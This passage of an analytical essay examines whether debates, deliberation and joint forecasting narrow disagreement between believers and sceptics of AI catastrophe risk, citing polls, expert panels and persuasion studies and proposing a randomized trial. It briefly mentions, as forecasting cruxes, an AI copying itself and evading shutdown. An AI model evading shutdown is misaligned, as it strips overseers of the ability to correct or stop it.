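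Before the event, 93 percent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent in a 2023 national poll. The audience then moved further in the same direction, which resembles Sunstein's group polarization more than a meeting of opponents, although most attendees listened rather than joined a discussion.

The event also seems to have created a disagreement within the audience. Beforehand, people's estimates of the risk were not significantly related to how much they knew about it. Afterwards, those who knew less gave significantly higher estimates, because newcomers had raised theirs and experts had not.

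## What does this record predict for engagement over AI risk?

Most participants in these experiments were partisans discussing politics, or voters discussing a minority they knew little about. AI-risk believers and sceptics differ from them in ways that could make agreement easier or harder to reach. For instance, their dispute is less tied to political party, and some of their questions will be answered in time.

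### Have views of AI risk become partisan?

In American polls from the autumn of 2026, results varied with the question. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought too slowly. These worries crossed party lines. About 8 in 10 adults considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and few thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it.

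The parties differ more clearly on how serious the risks of AI are. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious.

In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead. Many people on both sides therefore seem to accept that there is a danger but disagree about what to give up to reduce it.

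AI risk could quickly become a partisan issue. Trump has already opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, and voters often adopt their party's position on a bill once they learn what that position is. If party leaders take opposite sides on AI, the experiments on Democrats and Republicans will become a better guide to how the public argues about it.

### Do the two sides want different things?

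Conflicts over values are hard to settle with evidence, so it matters whether believers in AI risk and sceptics disagree about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted them into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

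They then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, excluding pairs by the same speaker. In 82 percent of the remaining pairs, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. The models looked for the root disagreements in these pairs, those that would remain even if the speakers resolved another one first.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
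|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts together account for about two thirds of the root disagreements, values for about one in nine, and definitions for the rest. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but their forecasts differ. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, and points out that there would be no second chance.

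The podcast's guests are not a representative sample, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them. They also leave many values unstated, and the models used to infer them may have missed some. Two people who both think extinction is unacceptable could disagree about how much risk to accept for new medicines or a lead over China, as the people in the Politico poll did.

If the dispute over AI risk is mainly about causes and forecasts, deep canvassing is a poor model, because no personal story can show whether superintelligence will arrive gradually. Koçak and colleagues argue that research can narrow disagreements about causes and that new evidence can narrow those about forecasts. They also warn that these disagreements could harden into conflicts over identity and values.

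### Trust, expertise and time

Some sceptics distrust the people who warn them. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd published an article arguing there was a significant chance of human-level general AI by 2030. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that many readers accused the article of repeating hype from AI companies' chief executives. Someone who thinks warnings about AI are a form of advertising is in Tom's position with the water company, and could reasonably become surer that there is no danger after reading one. But distrust is not universal, since the two teams who wrote *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* trusted each other enough to write an essay together.

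Committed believers and sceptics have also heard more of the arguments than most voters have on political issues. The Fox News viewers who watched CNN had more left to learn. So did the newcomers at the Harvard event, who raised their estimates much more than people who knew the subject well. An introductory talk or article should therefore change newcomers' views more than those of people who have spent years on the subject.

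Knowing more doesn't produce agreement, though. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on repeated surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Unlike disputes about veganism, the dispute over AI risk includes questions about what will happen by a given date. In mid-2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put that chance at 2 percent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progressed rapidly.

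Suppose two experts both accept those figures, but one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other gives it 70 percent. If slow progress is the only alternative, their overall estimates are

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 percent

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 percent.

Two people who expect different kinds of AI progress might still agree that the risk is 2 percent under one kind and 10 percent under the other. By 2030 they would know which kind had occurred, so they could come to agree on the risk without any discussion. But the median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration gave the same estimate whether or not AI became much better at coding by 2030. Moderate experts are therefore more likely to converge over time than people at the far ends of the dispute.

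### What each format is likely to do

The predictions in the table apply to committed believers and sceptics, except for public deliberation, where the participants would be a random sample of the public. The confidence ratings are judgements. High means roughly an 80 percent chance that a good trial would confirm the prediction, medium means about 65 percent, and low means little better than even.

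| Format | Beliefs | Feelings toward opponents | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the other side online for a month | Almost no change (high) | Little change, or colder if the posts are hostile (medium) | Some new facts, few new reasons (medium) |
| Stating the other side's case | Small shift toward it (low) | Slightly warmer (low) | Clear gain if opponents check the result (medium) |
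| Moderated private talks | Little convergence (high) | Warmer for a few weeks (medium) | Clear gain (medium) |
| Balanced public deliberation | Modest narrowing, mostly gone within a year (medium) | Much warmer at first (medium) | Clear gain (medium) |
| Joint forecasting | Little change until the questions have answers (high) | Little change (low) | Clear gain in knowing where the two sides differ (medium) |

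The prediction about following the other side online is based on the largest experiments, most of which found little or no change in opinions. The Twitter experiment found slight hardening after people were shown short messages from prominent partisans. A sceptic who wants to learn from believers would therefore probably do better with a few long articles than with a feed of posts about "doomers" and "boomers", the critics' names for the two camps.

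Stating the other side's case has the least certain effect on beliefs. People who listed reasons against their own view of universal basic income moved 5.5 points on a 100-point scale, but few of them had probably thought about it for as long as AI researchers have thought about AI. In 2023, the sceptics learned to summarise the believers' case well but hardly changed their estimates. If the aim is understanding, each side should judge how well the other has summarised its case.

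The 2023 collaboration is direct but limited evidence on moderated private talks. Over eight weeks, it closed only 8 percent of the gap in log-odds, so a shorter programme is unlikely to do much better. Warmth is easier to produce than agreement, but in the experiments with strangers it disappeared within about three months. Colleagues who keep meeting might stay warmer for longer. Talks about policy may be more productive, since the two teams in 2025 found several measures they could both support without agreeing on the risk.

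Members of the public could shift more because many have no firm view, and their opinions drew slightly closer together in the deliberative poll on chatbots. It is hard to predict whether deliberation would make people more or less worried about catastrophe, because that would depend on the briefing, the experts and recent news. Most people already agree that humans should stay in control of AI, so a question about slowing down at the risk of falling behind China would be a better test. The groups also need to include real sceptics, because an audience that is already worried may simply become more worried, as the one at Harvard did.

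Joint forecasting is the slowest method. Answering the best question from 2023 was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the median pair. The main benefit of joint forecasting is that it leaves a record, as Ege Erdil's written forecasts did.

AI could make forecasts about AI risk much cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, while a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. But a crux requires a conditional forecast, such as how the risk would change if AI learned to evade shutdown. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers still need to test. Some people may also distrust an AI's estimate of how dangerous AI is.

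### Did events succeed where argument failed?

One of the sceptics' best cruxes in 2023 was whether AI would be found able to copy itself and evade shutdown, but even that finding would hardly have changed the sceptic's view in the median pair. Nobody appears to have surveyed the 2023 participants again, but LEAP has repeated a related question about how much AI will matter by 2040.

The question uses a scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these average expected levels for people who answered both times.

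| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months without any organised discussion between them. Both groups moved in the same direction, and the group that had expected less moved further. The public hardly moved, so the gap between the public and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

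Rapid AI progress probably caused much of this change. During the survey, the typical panellist predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI would complete software tasks that take a human three to four hours, with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes. But everyone lived through the same progress, so there is no comparison group, and answering questions about AI every month may itself have changed some people's views. Most individuals also moved little, with 74 percent of the 264 experts and superforecasters staying within one level of their first forecast.

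Superforecasters could also have come to expect AI to matter much more without becoming more afraid of a catastrophe. In the same survey, 70 percent of them thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public.

The panel's estimates of catastrophe do not show whether opinions about the risk have changed, because the 2022 tournament had different participants and did not collect separate estimates for slow and rapid progress. In the newer survey, superforecasters took smaller disasters seriously. Their median estimate was a 70 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public. But many sceptics doubt that such an event could grow into something that threatens humanity.

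Believers have changed their forecasts too. In 2025 the *AI 2027* team moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. All four reasons they gave were about measurements of AI's abilities or impressions of new models, not opponents' arguments.

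By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged that this speedup had come five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

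If sceptics and believers both react to fast progress by expecting more of it, their expectations rise together without converging. Scoring past forecasts can show who was more accurate. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But a sceptic can accept these findings about speed and still think that people will keep powerful AI under control.

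### Two predictions from 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. New results are relevant to these predictions.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of AI on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with human forecasters. By July 2026, several AI systems had likely matched them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about unusual events.

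Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, although teams usually do better. The criticism of the comparison is fair, but it doesn't explain why AI improved so much in nine months. Parity between AI and human forecasters is compatible with a prediction that AI will not be *much* better. That prediction will fail only if AI forecasts much better than human teams that use AI themselves.

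*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters and raised more money for charity than professional canvassers. Donations are a stronger test than survey answers because donating costs money, but most donors would not say they had acted against their interests.

There is much less evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign of it there, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably doesn't extend to the real world. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI abilities take time to affect society. Believers can cite the experiments and sceptics can cite the lack of real-world evidence, so even a striking result may not change either side's view.

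Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have published a direct reply to either result. They are expanding their framework into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The book could usefully state how far an AI would have to outperform human teams before they counted the forecasting prediction as wrong.

### A trial that could answer the question

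A good trial would recruit people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 either above 10 percent or below 1 percent, and who are willing to take part in any of the five formats. Researchers would then randomly assign them to one format or to a control group that only answers the surveys. Requiring this willingness before assignment avoids the mismatch between participants and control group in Dallas. Deliberation groups would also include people with views in between, but the comparison would count only people from the two camps.

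The researchers would measure all three outcomes at the start, just after the programme and six months later:

- Belief is each person's probability of catastrophe, converted to log-odds.
- Feeling is a thermometer rating of believers and of sceptics.
- Understanding is a written version of the other side's case, which opponents rate without knowing who wrote it.

Writing the other side's case may itself change people's views, so only a random half of each group should do it at the start.

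The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is about 5 points on a typical feeling thermometer, close to the average for depolarization treatments. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the standard formula for comparing two groups gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392.

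The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm, the 0.84 from the chance of detection, and the 2 from comparing two uncertain averages. Each format and the control group therefore need about 390 people apiece. If a fifth drop out within six months, the researchers have to start with 490 per group, or 2,940 in all. By the same formula, comparing two groups of 11 people would reliably detect only effects of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which is larger than almost any effect in this field.

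If people's first and last answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answer cuts the required number of participants by about half. But the trial would need more people because members of the same discussion group influence one another, and because testing five formats on three outcomes calls for a stricter significance threshold. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take four times as many people. There are probably too few AI experts with firm views to fill such a trial, so most participants would have to be informed members of the public, with experts as a smaller group analysed separately.

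Researchers should score each person's change in belief as movement toward or away from the other side, and also as a rise or fall. If both sides became more worried, the sceptics' movement toward the believers and the believers' movement away from the sceptics would cancel out in the first score, but the second would show the rise. Researchers should also ask participants to forecast events within the six months, to check whether people who came closer together also became more accurate.

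At the current pace, several important AI models would probably appear before the final survey. The control group would learn about them at the same time as everyone else, so the change in its views over the six months would show roughly how much events shift people's views without organised engagement. The researchers could compare that change directly with the effect of each format.
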